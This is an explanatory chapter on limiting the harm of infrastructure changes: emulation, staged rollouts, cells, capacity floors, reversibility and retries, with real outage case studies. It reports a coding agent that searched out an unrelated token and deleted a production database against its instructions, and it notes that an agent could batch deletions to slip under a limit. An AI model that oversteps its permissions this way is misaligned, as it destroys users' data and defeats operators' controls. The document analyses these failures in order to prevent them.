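Engineers can learn how machines will respond to new settings by running the machines' own software on copies of them. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2017) describes how Microsoft did this for its network. The company loaded its production configurations into the manufacturers' router software and ran it on cloud virtual machines, thousands of devices at a time. Microsoft's engineers rehearsed planned operations there every day with their normal tools, and caught many problems that could have caused serious outages. Unlike a simulator such as Hoyan, an *emulator* like CrystalNet also reproduces the manufacturers' bugs.

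An operator at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, took a switch out of service by disabling a group of its connections, then enabled them again. On that manufacturer's switches, disabling the group also deletes the configuration lines that assign connections to it, and enabling it does not restore them. One connection therefore lost a setting that had made its path look longer, so all the traffic moved to that link and congested it. The two commands looked like exact opposites, and a simulator would have treated them that way unless somebody had already known about this behavior.

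Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Crescent* that about a third of ByteDance's network incidents over three years came from changes, and that 30% of those involved such quirks. ByteDance's emulator, Crescent, runs every core device and a sample of the rest, less than 2% of the fleet. CrystalNet saved resources by calculating a boundary beyond which a change should have no effect, but Gao and colleagues estimate that this method could have missed about 60% of their incidents.

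ByteDance introduced Crescent in 2020 and made it compulsory for critical network changes around mid-2022. Incidents per thousand changes fell steadily over that time. The company gives no comparison group, and its network grew 7.5-fold over the same years, so how much of the decline Crescent caused is uncertain. ByteDance also had not yet measured how closely the emulated forwarding tables matched the real ones.

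Crescent still misses congestion, uneven traffic and failing hardware. In one case, one of Crescent's emulated switches had a route to the production network and sent its logs to the real monitoring system. That system could not distinguish it from a real switch, so operators spent a great deal of effort investigating broken links that did not exist.

*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google engineers have since combined emulation with verification. The routers' own software builds the forwarding tables, and a verifier then searches those tables for every packet that would go astray. The engineers had first tried Batfish, a popular verifier that builds the tables from a model of router behavior. It could not read any of the 1,500 production configurations they tried, because the configurations used features it did not support. In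 a test with three routers, Batfish wrongly reported that one could not reach another because it had ignored a line that set a network address. The line came earlier in the configuration than Batfish's model allowed, but the real router software accepted it.

The Google team's copy of 30 routers took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three more to settle after loading millions of routes. *Aether* (2026), a paper on checking networks with AI agents, describes a general trade-off between fidelity and scale, with models at one end and physical replicas at the other. Like a simulation, each emulation run shows only one of the states the network might settle into. Krentsel and colleagues suggest running several emulations in parallel, but these may still miss a bug that depends on rare timing.

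### Copied traffic and live trials

An emulated network has no customers, so engineers can learn little from it about speed under load. They can instead *replay* recorded requests to a copy of the service running the new version, or send the copy *shadow traffic*, a duplicate of each live request, while customers still get the old version's answers. They can then compare the two versions' answers, errors and response times under realistic demand. Requests that change something are harder to copy. A duplicate order must not charge the customer twice, so engineers have to replace the payment company's system with a simulated one, and the test no longer covers payment.

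Shadow traffic also does not show how customers would react to the new version. Suppose the delivery company tests a slower version of its quoting service on shadow traffic. The shops' programs still get prompt answers from the old version, so they do not retry. Without those retries, the feedback loop that would keep the new version overloaded cannot start, so the test would show some slow answers instead of a collapse.

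Only a trial on the live system includes those reactions. Facebook (2021) runs "storm" exercises, deliberately taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see how the rest of the system responds. An exercise that goes wrong also does real harm, which is presumably one reason why Facebook had never tried one on its *backbone*, the network that links all its data centres.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

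On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook ran a command meant to assess the available capacity of its backbone network. The command accidentally disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

The failure then spread through a safeguard. Facebook's name servers, which direct the rest of the internet to its machines, stop announcing their own addresses if they cannot reach the data centres. That is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but this time every site did it, and nobody outside could find Facebook. Many of the company's tools for investigating outages depended on the name servers, so they stopped working too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained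 Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Experience from the storms helped Facebook restore its services gradually, avoiding a surge that might have caused new crashes.

The command was supposed to measure something, as was the Prisma comparison that emptied a live database in July. Both had side effects that a reader would not guess from their purpose. An agent that treats every checking command, including a dry run, as harmless will sometimes make the change it meant to preview.

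The audit tool failed in a different way, because it should have blocked the command and did not. Engineers can look for such faults on a test network by giving the tool commands it must block, and repeating the test whenever the tool changes. A simple forecast would also have been enough to stop this command, since anyone who had seen beforehand that it would disconnect every backbone link would surely not have run it, even without predicting what the name servers would do.

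### Measuring predictions by language models

Agents also preview changes by reasoning about their effects. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on six small services, such as a bank ledger and a shopping cart. Each model saw a service's code, some past requests and responses, and one change to the code or the stored data, then had to predict the responses to 40 later requests. In one scenario, a changed line made a *rate limiter*, which caps how much each customer may use, reject any request for a single unit. It rejected three of the later requests, and three others got different responses only because the rejections had left the usage counters lower than they would have been.

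The four models predicted 54% to 62% of the changed responses exactly when they could see the correct responses to recent requests. This fell to 23% to 29% without those responses, and to 25% to 33% when the models worked from their own earlier predictions. They predicted all 40 responses correctly in at most 1.2% of scenarios. Assuming that the change had no effect gave the right answer for 75.7% of all requests, more than any model achieved, but missed every changed response. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and might do better, but real infrastructure is much harder to predict than six small programs. The results favour short steps, in which an agent makes one change, reads the real response and only then predicts the next.

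Predicting which parts of a system will break is a coarser task. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing it on artificial systems of connected programs. One follows a map of known dependencies and marks everything the change could reach. The other is a language model trained on the results of changes the researchers had run. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of predicted breakages that happen with the share of actual breakages that the method predicts. The map scored 0.431 and the trained model 0.571. If seven programs broke and each method named seven, these scores would mean that the map got about three right and the model about four.

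The map was better at predicting failures that spread through connections it contained, while the model did better when the connection was missing from the map. Failures of the second kind remain very hard to predict. On real software libraries, the model's F1 score on them rose only from 0.142 to 0.198 when it could also see how each program used the changed part.

Even a weak forecast can show where to test. Su and colleagues derive a rule from three costs: adapting a program in advance, leaving it broken, and checking whether it would break. With p the predicted probability of breakage, a check is worthwhile when

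$$c_{\text{check}} + p\,c_{\text{adapt}} < \min(c_{\text{adapt}},\; p\,c_{\text{broken}})$$

Suppose checking a program takes the shop 0.1 hours of work, adapting it takes 1 hour, and leaving it broken causes 20 hours of work. The agent should then ignore a program if the probability p that the change breaks it is below about 0.5%, adapt it without checking if p is above 90%, and check it in between. Because the middle range is so wide, the agent will usually still check the program even if its estimate of p is poor.

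### Lists and forecasts

Previews are much better at checking some of the shop's invariants than others. "No outsider can connect to the database" depends mostly on settings, so a checker can test it against the planned configuration if the plan is current and covers every relevant object. "Pages stay fast on the busiest day" depends on how programs and customers behave, which no plan or dry run includes.

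Suppose the agent proposes removing the shop's third web server. The plan names the one server it would destroy, so a policy can reliably refuse the change if that is the wrong server. Whether the other two can handle the traffic is a forecast, which may come from a load test, a formula or the agent's own reasoning. A forecast that they can't is a good reason to refuse the change, but even if the forecast is favorable, the shop needs a way to limit the damage in case it is wrong.

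## Limiting how far and how fast a mistake can spread

When a forecast is wrong, the harm depends on how many customers the change reaches before somebody stops it. Engineers call the share of users, machines or data that one mistake can reach its *blast radius*. They limit it by applying each change to only a small part of the system until they have seen how it behaves there. This approach accepts that some changes will be bad, and it doesn't require engineers to describe the system's good states, as an invariant does, or a change's intended effect, as a relational specification does.

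For a change that spreads at a steady pace, the harm is easy to estimate. If it reaches r customers a minute, and engineers need t₁ minutes to notice the fault and t₂ minutes to stop it, the number of customers it affects is

$$N = r \times (t_1 + t_2)$$

A low r limited the damage on 20 February 2026 at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new clean-up program that was supposed to delete only the blocks of internet addresses that customers wanted removed. It requested the list with an empty filter, and Cloudflare's system returned every customer's blocks. The program worked through them one after another, so about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

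The program was removing about 22 blocks a minute, so it would have needed more than three hours to remove them all. Cloudflare now plans an automatic stop for withdrawals that are too fast or too broad. A stop that tripped at 1% of the blocks, for example, would have ended this deletion in about two minutes.

### Dividing a service into cells

An unnoticed fault eventually reaches every customer, even if it spreads slowly, unless something separates the customers. AWS's guide for engineers, *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), recommends dividing a service into *cells*, much as bulkheads divide a ship to confine flooding to one compartment. Each cell is a complete copy of the service that handles a fixed group of customers and shares no data with the other cells. A thin layer of software called the cell router sends each request to the right cell. With ten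 equal cells, a fault confined to one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

The delivery company could split its quoting service, which handles 1,000 requests a second, into ten cells that handle 100 each. A backup job that slowed one cell could still set off a retry storm there, and the cell would be certain to recover only if demand fell below 25 customers a second. But nine shops out of ten would get their quotes as usual. If the same job started in all ten cells at midnight, they could collapse together, so engineers also have to stagger jobs and changes across cells.

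Cells also make limits easier to find. Because each cell has a fixed maximum size, engineers can load a copy of one until it breaks, a test that would cost too much on an entire large service. As the company grows, it adds cells instead of enlarging them, so the measured limit stays valid until the software changes. AWS says splitting a service into cells need not take more machines, since a service with 30 machines can divide the same 30 among its cells. However, one cell can't use another's spare capacity, and a very large customer may not fit in any cell.

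The cells still share the router and the control plane, which creates cells and moves customers between them. AWS wants the router to only route requests, so that less in it can fail. An infrastructure agent with full permissions on the control plane could damage every cell.

### Releasing a change in stages

In a *staged rollout*, engineers release a change to a small share of customers and check errors and response times before going further. If the readings cross an agreed threshold, software automatically restores the old version. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company releases software this way, first to its own employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team has to decide beforehand which readings count as failure and how to respond.

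Suppose a company releases a bad change to 1%, then 10%, 50% and 100% of its customers. At each stage before the last, the engineers have an 80% chance of catching the fault and reversing the change before the next stage begins.

| Largest stage reached | Probability | Customers exposed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 10% | 1.6% |
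| 50% | 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 100% | 0.8% |

The expected exposure is the sum of the last column, 4.8% of customers, and only one bad change in 125 reaches every customer. If the company skipped the 1% stage and began at 10%, the expected exposure would rise to 20%.

This calculation multiplies the probabilities as if the checks were independent, so that a fault nobody saw at 1% has a fresh 80% chance of discovery at 10%. That is roughly right for a fault that affects a few customers at random, since a larger group makes it easier to see. But a fault can also be *dormant*, which means that it does nothing until some later event triggers it. Suppose 80% of bad changes cause visible errors in the first stage and the other 20% are dormant. The first check still catches 80%, but the later ones catch nothing more:

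$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 20.8\%$$

The expected exposure is more than four times as large, and one bad change in five now reaches everybody. Adding more stages can't bring the figure below 20%.

Waiting between stages helps when a fault appears after a fixed delay. Suppose the stages are an hour apart, and a new version slowly fills each server's memory and crashes it after eight hours. Every server has the new version after three hours, but the servers crash in the order they received it. The first 1% crash at the eighth hour and the next group an hour later, so the engineers have an hour to restore the old version on the rest. The interval between stages must therefore be longer than the time they need to notice a fault and reverse it.

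In October 2025, Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers customers' websites from more than 200 sites around the world, had much shorter intervals between stages. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that every customer's configuration change went through stages with a health check at each, but the whole rollout took only about five to ten minutes. On 29 October, a faulty configuration passed every check and reached every site before the crashes began, because it crashed servers during a clean-up step that ran after they had reported success. The system had also saved the faulty configuration as the "last known good" version, which automatic rollbacks restore.

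An outage on 9 October had been much smaller. The stages blocked another faulty configuration, but engineers then bypassed them during a manual clean-up. The configuration reached the next stage, where it reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. The two outages suggest that stages contain damage when a fault shows early, but the faults were different, so the comparison can't show how much damage the stages prevented.

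Each Front Door server now finishes processing a configuration before it reports success. Microsoft has also added a process it calls the Food Taster, which loads each new configuration first and serves no customers. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave it a deliberately faulty configuration. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Azure Front Door* that the Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing.

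### Data that went round the stages

A fault in Google Cloud lay dormant until its trigger arrived everywhere at once. Google's full report, which its customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes the failure. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and stays within the customer's quota. It runs separately in each region, with a regional copy of the policies. On 29 May 2025, Google added new quota checks and released them region by region. The new code would crash on a policy with blank fields, but it ran only after a particular policy change, which did not happen during the rollout.

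On 12 June, Google added a policy that mistakenly contained blank fields. Because quotas apply worldwide, the system copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in all of them. The regions ran their software separately but shared their data. Google had tested the new code in a staged rollout without the policy, and it did not roll out the policy in stages.

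Google had built an off switch for the new code. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned the code off within 40, after which the smaller regions started to recover. In some larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all read the same database at once and overloaded it, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google could not post a notice for about the first hour because the outage had also taken down its status page.

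Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to roll out global data in increments, leaving time to detect problems. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind *feature flags*, switches that turn new code on for a few projects at a time. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in its test environment. That seems right only if someone had also tested a policy with blank fields there, because turning the code on would not by itself have caused the crash.

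Google also wants Service Control to *fail open*, meaning that it serves requests when a check breaks down. This is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is some excess use, but failing open on a file's read-permission check would expose the file.

A file produced by Cloudflare's own systems caused its outage of 18 November 2025. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a program or a person, and the file lists the model's *features*, the traits it looks at. A program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network, because attackers change their methods quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). That day, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The program's query then also returned a second set of tables, which added duplicate features to the file. The file normally had about 60 features,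 and the software on each machine reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

The engineers had rolled out the database change gradually, but this made the fault harder to diagnose. The program produced a bad file only when its query ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. Failures began at 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The software had two parts of an envelope, a quantity it could measure (the number of features) and a known limit (200), but it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. If each machine had kept the previous file, websites would have stayed up with slightly outdated bot detection.

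Cloudflare (2025) reports that a second outage followed on 5 December. Engineers were releasing an urgent security protection in stages when they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support it. They turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to every machine within seconds. This exposed an old bug, which for about 25 minutes affected customers with about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The setting had reached the whole network by 08:48, and automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50. In the formula above, r was so large that faster detection would hardly have helped.

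Cloudflare then set out to treat configuration like software. By May 2026 it had built Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if health readings worsen. Machines that receive an unreadable file now keep the old one where they can. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the free customers' copies first. It plausibly predicts that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The faulty clean-up program of February 2026 was part of this project. It was meant to replace a risky manual task, but it was in a system that engineers had not yet moved to staged releases.

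A staged rollout can also stop being staged when it resumes after a pause. Microsoft's *Azure status history* includes a plan to resume paused operating system updates in stages instead of on many network gateways at once.

### A floor under capacity

Engineers can also limit the size and speed of any single operation. Amazon did this after an outage of S3, its storage service, on 28 February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2017), an authorised employee investigating slow billing followed an established procedure to remove a few servers but mistyped one input. The command removed many more servers than intended, including some that supported S3's index, which records where every file is, and the system that allocates space for new files.

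S3 can normally lose a good deal of capacity without trouble, but both parts had lost so much that they needed a full restart. Amazon had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years, S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart took longer than expected. S3 worked normally again more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update its status page because the tool for updating it depended on S3.

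Amazon changed the removal tool in two ways. It now removes servers more slowly, and it refuses any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum required capacity. If n servers are running and somebody asks to remove k of them, the tool requires

$$n - k \ge n_{\min}$$

Suppose part of a system has 100 servers and needs at least 70. An engineer means to remove 4 but types 40. That would leave 60, so the tool blocks the removal. If the engineer types 24 instead, 76 would remain, so the tool allows it. But if the tool removes only two servers every ten minutes, removing all 24 takes two hours, and the engineer has time to notice the mistake.

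This floor is a true operating envelope in software, though a small one. The tool can count the servers, engineers can find the minimum with a load test, and removing servers slowly gives warning. The fallback is to leave the servers alone, which is about as safe as a fallback can be. Like a relief valve, the floor works whatever the cause. It would also stop the second of the two agents in He and Yu's example if the tool checks the count and removes the server in one locked step.

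Like the load limits for the shop's web servers, the minimum needs a margin for breakdowns and needs updating when traffic or the software changes. If ten servers might fail before anyone could replace them, the limit should be 80 instead of 70. The tool also counts servers without checking what they store, so it would let an engineer remove four servers that hold the only copies of a file.

Google applies the same idea to its agents. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent that wants to take a site out of service must go through a separate control system, which verifies that enough capacity remains and enforces company-wide rate limits. The same checks apply to people. Engineers also have an emergency switch that pauses every agent action in progress. The cap that AWS promised for its load balancers after October 2025 is a similar limit.

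### Slower fixes

All these limits delay good changes as well as bad ones. A Front Door configuration used to take five to ten minutes to spread. After its October outages, Microsoft lengthened that to about 45 minutes. By March 2026, with the Food Taster in place, Tiwari and colleagues had cut it to about 20 and were aiming for 15. A customer who needs to block an attack has to wait that long for full protection.

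A fast route for emergencies can also spread mistakes quickly. Both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages came through fast routes that existed largely for security reasons. An emergency route is safer if it can only restore an earlier version or switch something off, but some risk remains, since the change behind the 5 December outage switched something off.

Slow releases also keep old and new versions running side by side for longer. Front Door's own software takes two to three weeks to reach every site. The faulty configuration of 29 October came from a sequence of changes made across two versions of the control plane, a combination that testing either version alone could miss.

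The delay is a bigger problem with agents because they produce more changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting times to become bottlenecks as AI writes more of the code. If a rollout takes a day and agents make 20 changes a day, engineers must either bundle the changes or let rollouts overlap. If a bundle of 20 changes fails, any of them might be responsible, and restoring the old version also removes the other 19, which might include a security fix. The Google engineers recommend switching off only the faulty feature or having AI write a quick patch. But with a patch, engineers would be releasing another new change during an outage.

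### Many small changes

Limiting how many customers each change can affect does not limit the total effect of many changes. Suppose 5% of changes are bad, and each bad one exposes 4.8% of customers on average. A team that makes one change a day releases 1.5 bad changes in 30 days, exposing about 7% of customers. An agent that makes 20 changes a day with the same error rate releases 30 bad changes, and the average customer is exposed to 1.4 of them. To expose customers to no more bad changes than the team does, the agent would need an error rate one-twentieth as high, or 0.25%.

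An agent can also defeat the purpose of a limit without breaking it. If a tool refuses to delete more than 100 customer records at a time, an agent that works in batches of 90 can delete 36,000 with 400 commands. It may do this without trying to evade the rule, since batches are a sensible way to do a large job. Engineers can cap the total deleted per day across all agents and sessions, but slower losses will still get through. The capacity floor stops slow losses too, because it checks how many servers remain rather than how many each command removes. An agent that removed one server a day would still have to stop when 70 remained. Engineers can set such a floor only for something they have thought to count, such as servers or the backups that the shop's agent deleted.

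The size of a change is also hard to measure. The slip in the shop's address block, from /24 to /4, changed only one character, so a limit on edited lines or commands would not stop it. The number of customers or machines a change affects is a better measure, and a preview can sometimes show it.

Stopping a bad change does not repair what it has already done. After Cloudflare's engineers halted the deletion of address blocks in February, no more customers lost service, but restoring service to those already affected took more than four hours. Around 800 of the 1,100 blocks came back when the engineers reversed the withdrawals. For the other 300 or so, the system had also deleted the settings that connected each block to Cloudflare's services, and the engineers had to restore those settings by hand.

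## Operations that cannot be undone

Cloudflare's engineers found some of the mistaken deletions of February 2026 much easier to reverse than others. A popular proposal for limiting agents builds on this difference. If mistakes are easy to undo, an agent may act freely when its action can be reversed, and needs a person's approval only when it cannot.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and defend software, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common form of the rule, in which the agent should ask a person if an action is irreversible, exceeds a spending limit, or looks too unlikely to succeed. *Parallax* (2026) adds that the software around the agent should save enough state before any destructive action to allow a rollback.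 Reversibility is an attractive criterion because engineers only have to predict whether they could undo a change, not whether the change is good.

### Degrees of reversibility

Some mistakes are easier to take back than others:

| Degree | Example in the shop | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Restored exactly | The agent spoils an unpublished page, and an engineer restores the saved text | Nothing |
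| Restored with loss | The agent deletes the orders table, and engineers restore last night's backup | Today's orders and the hours the repair takes |
| Compensated | The agent charges a customer twice, then refunds one payment | Card fees and some goodwill |
| Not recoverable | The agent publishes a password, pays a fraudster, or deletes the only copy of the product photos | The secret, the money or the photos |

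A leaked secret is the clearest case of the last kind. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases, and decrypted some customers' variables, the settings in which they often keep passwords. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), this affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Customers could replace the passwords, but they could not take back anything the attacker had already copied. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, also warns users of Prisma's hosted databases that creating a new credential does not disable the old one.

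Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state. They sort actions into five classes, including one for actions that change nothing, and suggest a policy for each. Under these policies, an agent may make an exactly restorable change and report it afterwards, but should never take an irreversible action on its own.

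They applied the classes to 536 tools that AI agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with suggestions from an AI model, and the new label matched the original in only 75 cases and was stricter in 67. The boundary between reversible and irreversible is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and it may leave people with many actions to approve. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who see too many approval prompts start to click "approve" by reflex.

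### The same deletion with and without a way back

A command u is exactly reversible from a state x if some available command v leads back:

$$F(F(x,u),v) = x$$

The condition depends on x as well as u. If u deletes the shop's database and an intact backup exists, v is the command that restores the database. If the agent has already deleted the 30 nightly backups, no such v exists. Deleting the backups leaves the database intact but makes a later deletion of it irreversible.

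The command v must also be available when somebody needs it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes recovery procedures that pass their tests but would also be lost if the credentials they depend on were compromised. For example, a backup cannot be restored if the only copy of its password was in the deleted database.

Whether an operation can be undone sometimes depends on how it is requested. Until late April 2026, Railway customers who used the website to delete a *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a database, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through Railway's API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. After one customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the window covered only deletions made on the website.

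### The PocketOS deletion

Eleven days later, on 24 April, the same command deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, searched for a token that would allow the deletion, and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

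Published accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that it was an AWS key. The founder, Crane, and the hosting provider, Railway, both say it was a Railway API token, and both reproduce the request, which went to Railway. Crane adds that he had created the token to manage website addresses and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was on the user's machine and had access to the whole account.

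Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

The deletion seemed to have destroyed the backups too. Railway kept them in the same volume and warned in its manual that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Stripe, the payment company, was still charging some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

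Railway later recovered the data, as Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Cooper said his team recovered it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, though Crane wrote in his post that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* attributes the recovery to a copy that the agent could not reach.

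The deletion therefore turned out to be recoverable with some lost time, but neither the agent nor Crane could have known that beforehand. A rule that requires a person's approval for irreversible operations should have treated it as irreversible. The agent's instructions already forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but it ignored them. Nothing in the platform stopped it, just as nothing in the platform stopped the agent that mistook a live database for a scratch copy in July.

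### Moving the boundary outward

Engineers can also make more operations reversible. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), and Abdelwahab says Railway now delays deleting backups too. In this approach, called *soft deletion*, the platform hides the data immediately but erases it later.

A deletion delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. Nobody noticed that the shop's nightly backups had been deleted for 19 days, so a 30-day delay would have saved them but a 48-hour delay would not. Recovery also has to work. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway user reports reattaching a volume that was still waiting for deletion but being unable to open the data.

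*Versioned storage* keeps the old copy of a file when somebody overwrites or deletes it. It protects against a mistaken edit that nobody notices for weeks, if the storage keeps old versions for that long and the agent has no permission to delete them.

Backups need the same separation. SecureWorld recommends keeping them in a separate account or even with a separate vendor. The shop could let its nightly job add backups but not delete them, and keep the credentials that can delete them away from the agent. A second live copy of the database does not protect against deletions, because it copies them too.

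Network engineers use a *confirmed commit* for changes that might cut off their own access. The router applies the new configuration and starts a timer, often set to ten minutes. If the engineer doesn't confirm the change in that time, the router restores the old configuration, without needing a working connection to the control plane. So if an agent accidentally disconnects itself, it can't confirm the change, and the router undoes it. But if the agent confirms automatically, without first testing the connections that other people use, the timer protects only the agent's own access.

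A *staged migration* does something similar for changes to a database's structure. Suppose the shop stores each customer's address as one piece of text and the agent wants to split it into street, town and postcode. Converting everything and deleting the old column in one step would lose any address that the agent split wrongly. Instead, the agent can proceed in stages:

1. Add the three new columns and leave the old one alone.
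2. Change the website to write each address in both forms.
3. Convert the existing addresses.
4. Change the website to read the new columns.
5. Delete the old column after a few weeks without problems.

Until the last stage, the engineers can go back by making the website read the old column, which is still up to date. Only the last stage needs a person's approval.

All these methods take storage and time, and they sometimes keep data that should be deleted. If the agent accidentally puts the customer table in a public folder, delaying its deletion while leaving it readable would make the leak worse.

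### Payments and lost replies

Restoring a backup cannot reverse a payment, because the money is in somebody else's system. The best available remedy is *compensation*, a later action that offsets the effect of an irreversible one. Suppose a shop must charge a card, reserve a kettle and book a courier to fill an order. If the courier booking fails, the shop can release the kettle and refund the card. Engineers call a sequence of steps a *saga* if each step has a compensating action.

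To compensate correctly, the agent has to know which steps took effect, and it may not know. If the payment company charges the card but its reply gets lost, the agent sees only an error. Trying again could charge the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested how agents handle faults in simulated business services. Each task was run twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, which used 12 tasks and two small open models, the fault was a lost reply. The service made the requested change, but its reply never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost reply in the paired run only 46.7% of the time. When the agents simply retried, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second payment.

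Newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 65.6% of trials and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 51.3%. The timing of the fault mattered a great deal. On four tasks with several steps, the two commercial models recovered at these rates:

| When the fault happened | Retry immediately | Check the result, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2% | 76.9% |
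| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43.1% | 75.0% |

An agent that checks first can see when a change is already complete and nothing remains to be done. Checking helps much less with a half-finished change, because the agent must also know how to repair it. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main study, so it needs further testing.

The most effective remedy was to change the services. An *idempotency key* is a label that stays the same on every retry, so the service can recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result without acting again. When keys were added only on the agents' side, the commercial models recovered in only 33.2% of cases because most services ignored the keys. When all 12 services recognised them, recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates.

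The key must remain the same even if the request changes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that a model rewrites its request on each attempt, so a key calculated from the wording may not match. Jarmak's remedy is to record the operation's identity before sending anything, so that whichever program takes over retries with it.

### When a retry is safe

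An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a kettle's price to £40 is idempotent, but adding £1 to it is not. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) shows that idempotence is not enough to make a retry safe, because the first attempt may still be in transit when the retry succeeds.

Suppose that the agent sets the price to £40, gets no reply and tries again. The second attempt works, and the agent then lowers the price to £35 for a sale. If the delayed first attempt now arrives, the price goes back to £40. Write A for setting the price to £40, B for setting it to £35, and a semicolon for "and then". A late copy of A is harmless only if

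$$A;A = A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A;B;A = A;B$$

The price change satisfies the first equation but not the second. "Create this customer's account if none exists" satisfies both when B edits the account, because a late copy finds the account and does nothing. It fails if B deletes the account, because the late copy would recreate it.

Li ran 27 checks in which the service made the change but its reply never arrived, dividing them equally among three rules:

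| Rule | Completed correctly | Completed wrongly | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry whenever the operation is idempotent | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait for the first attempt's reply | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Continue only if a late copy would be harmless | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The last rule is the best of the three, but it requires someone to describe each operation accurately. Li chose the cases to test particular mechanisms, so they do not show how common the problem is.

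The equations also assume that each operation happens in one step. Li tested a file-writing tool that its developers had labelled idempotent. The tool first emptied the file and then wrote the new text. In all three runs without protection, the retry reported success, and then the delayed first attempt emptied the file and rewrote it. The final text was right, but if the shop's firewall had loaded its rules from the file while it was empty, it would have found none.

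### Recovery in real use

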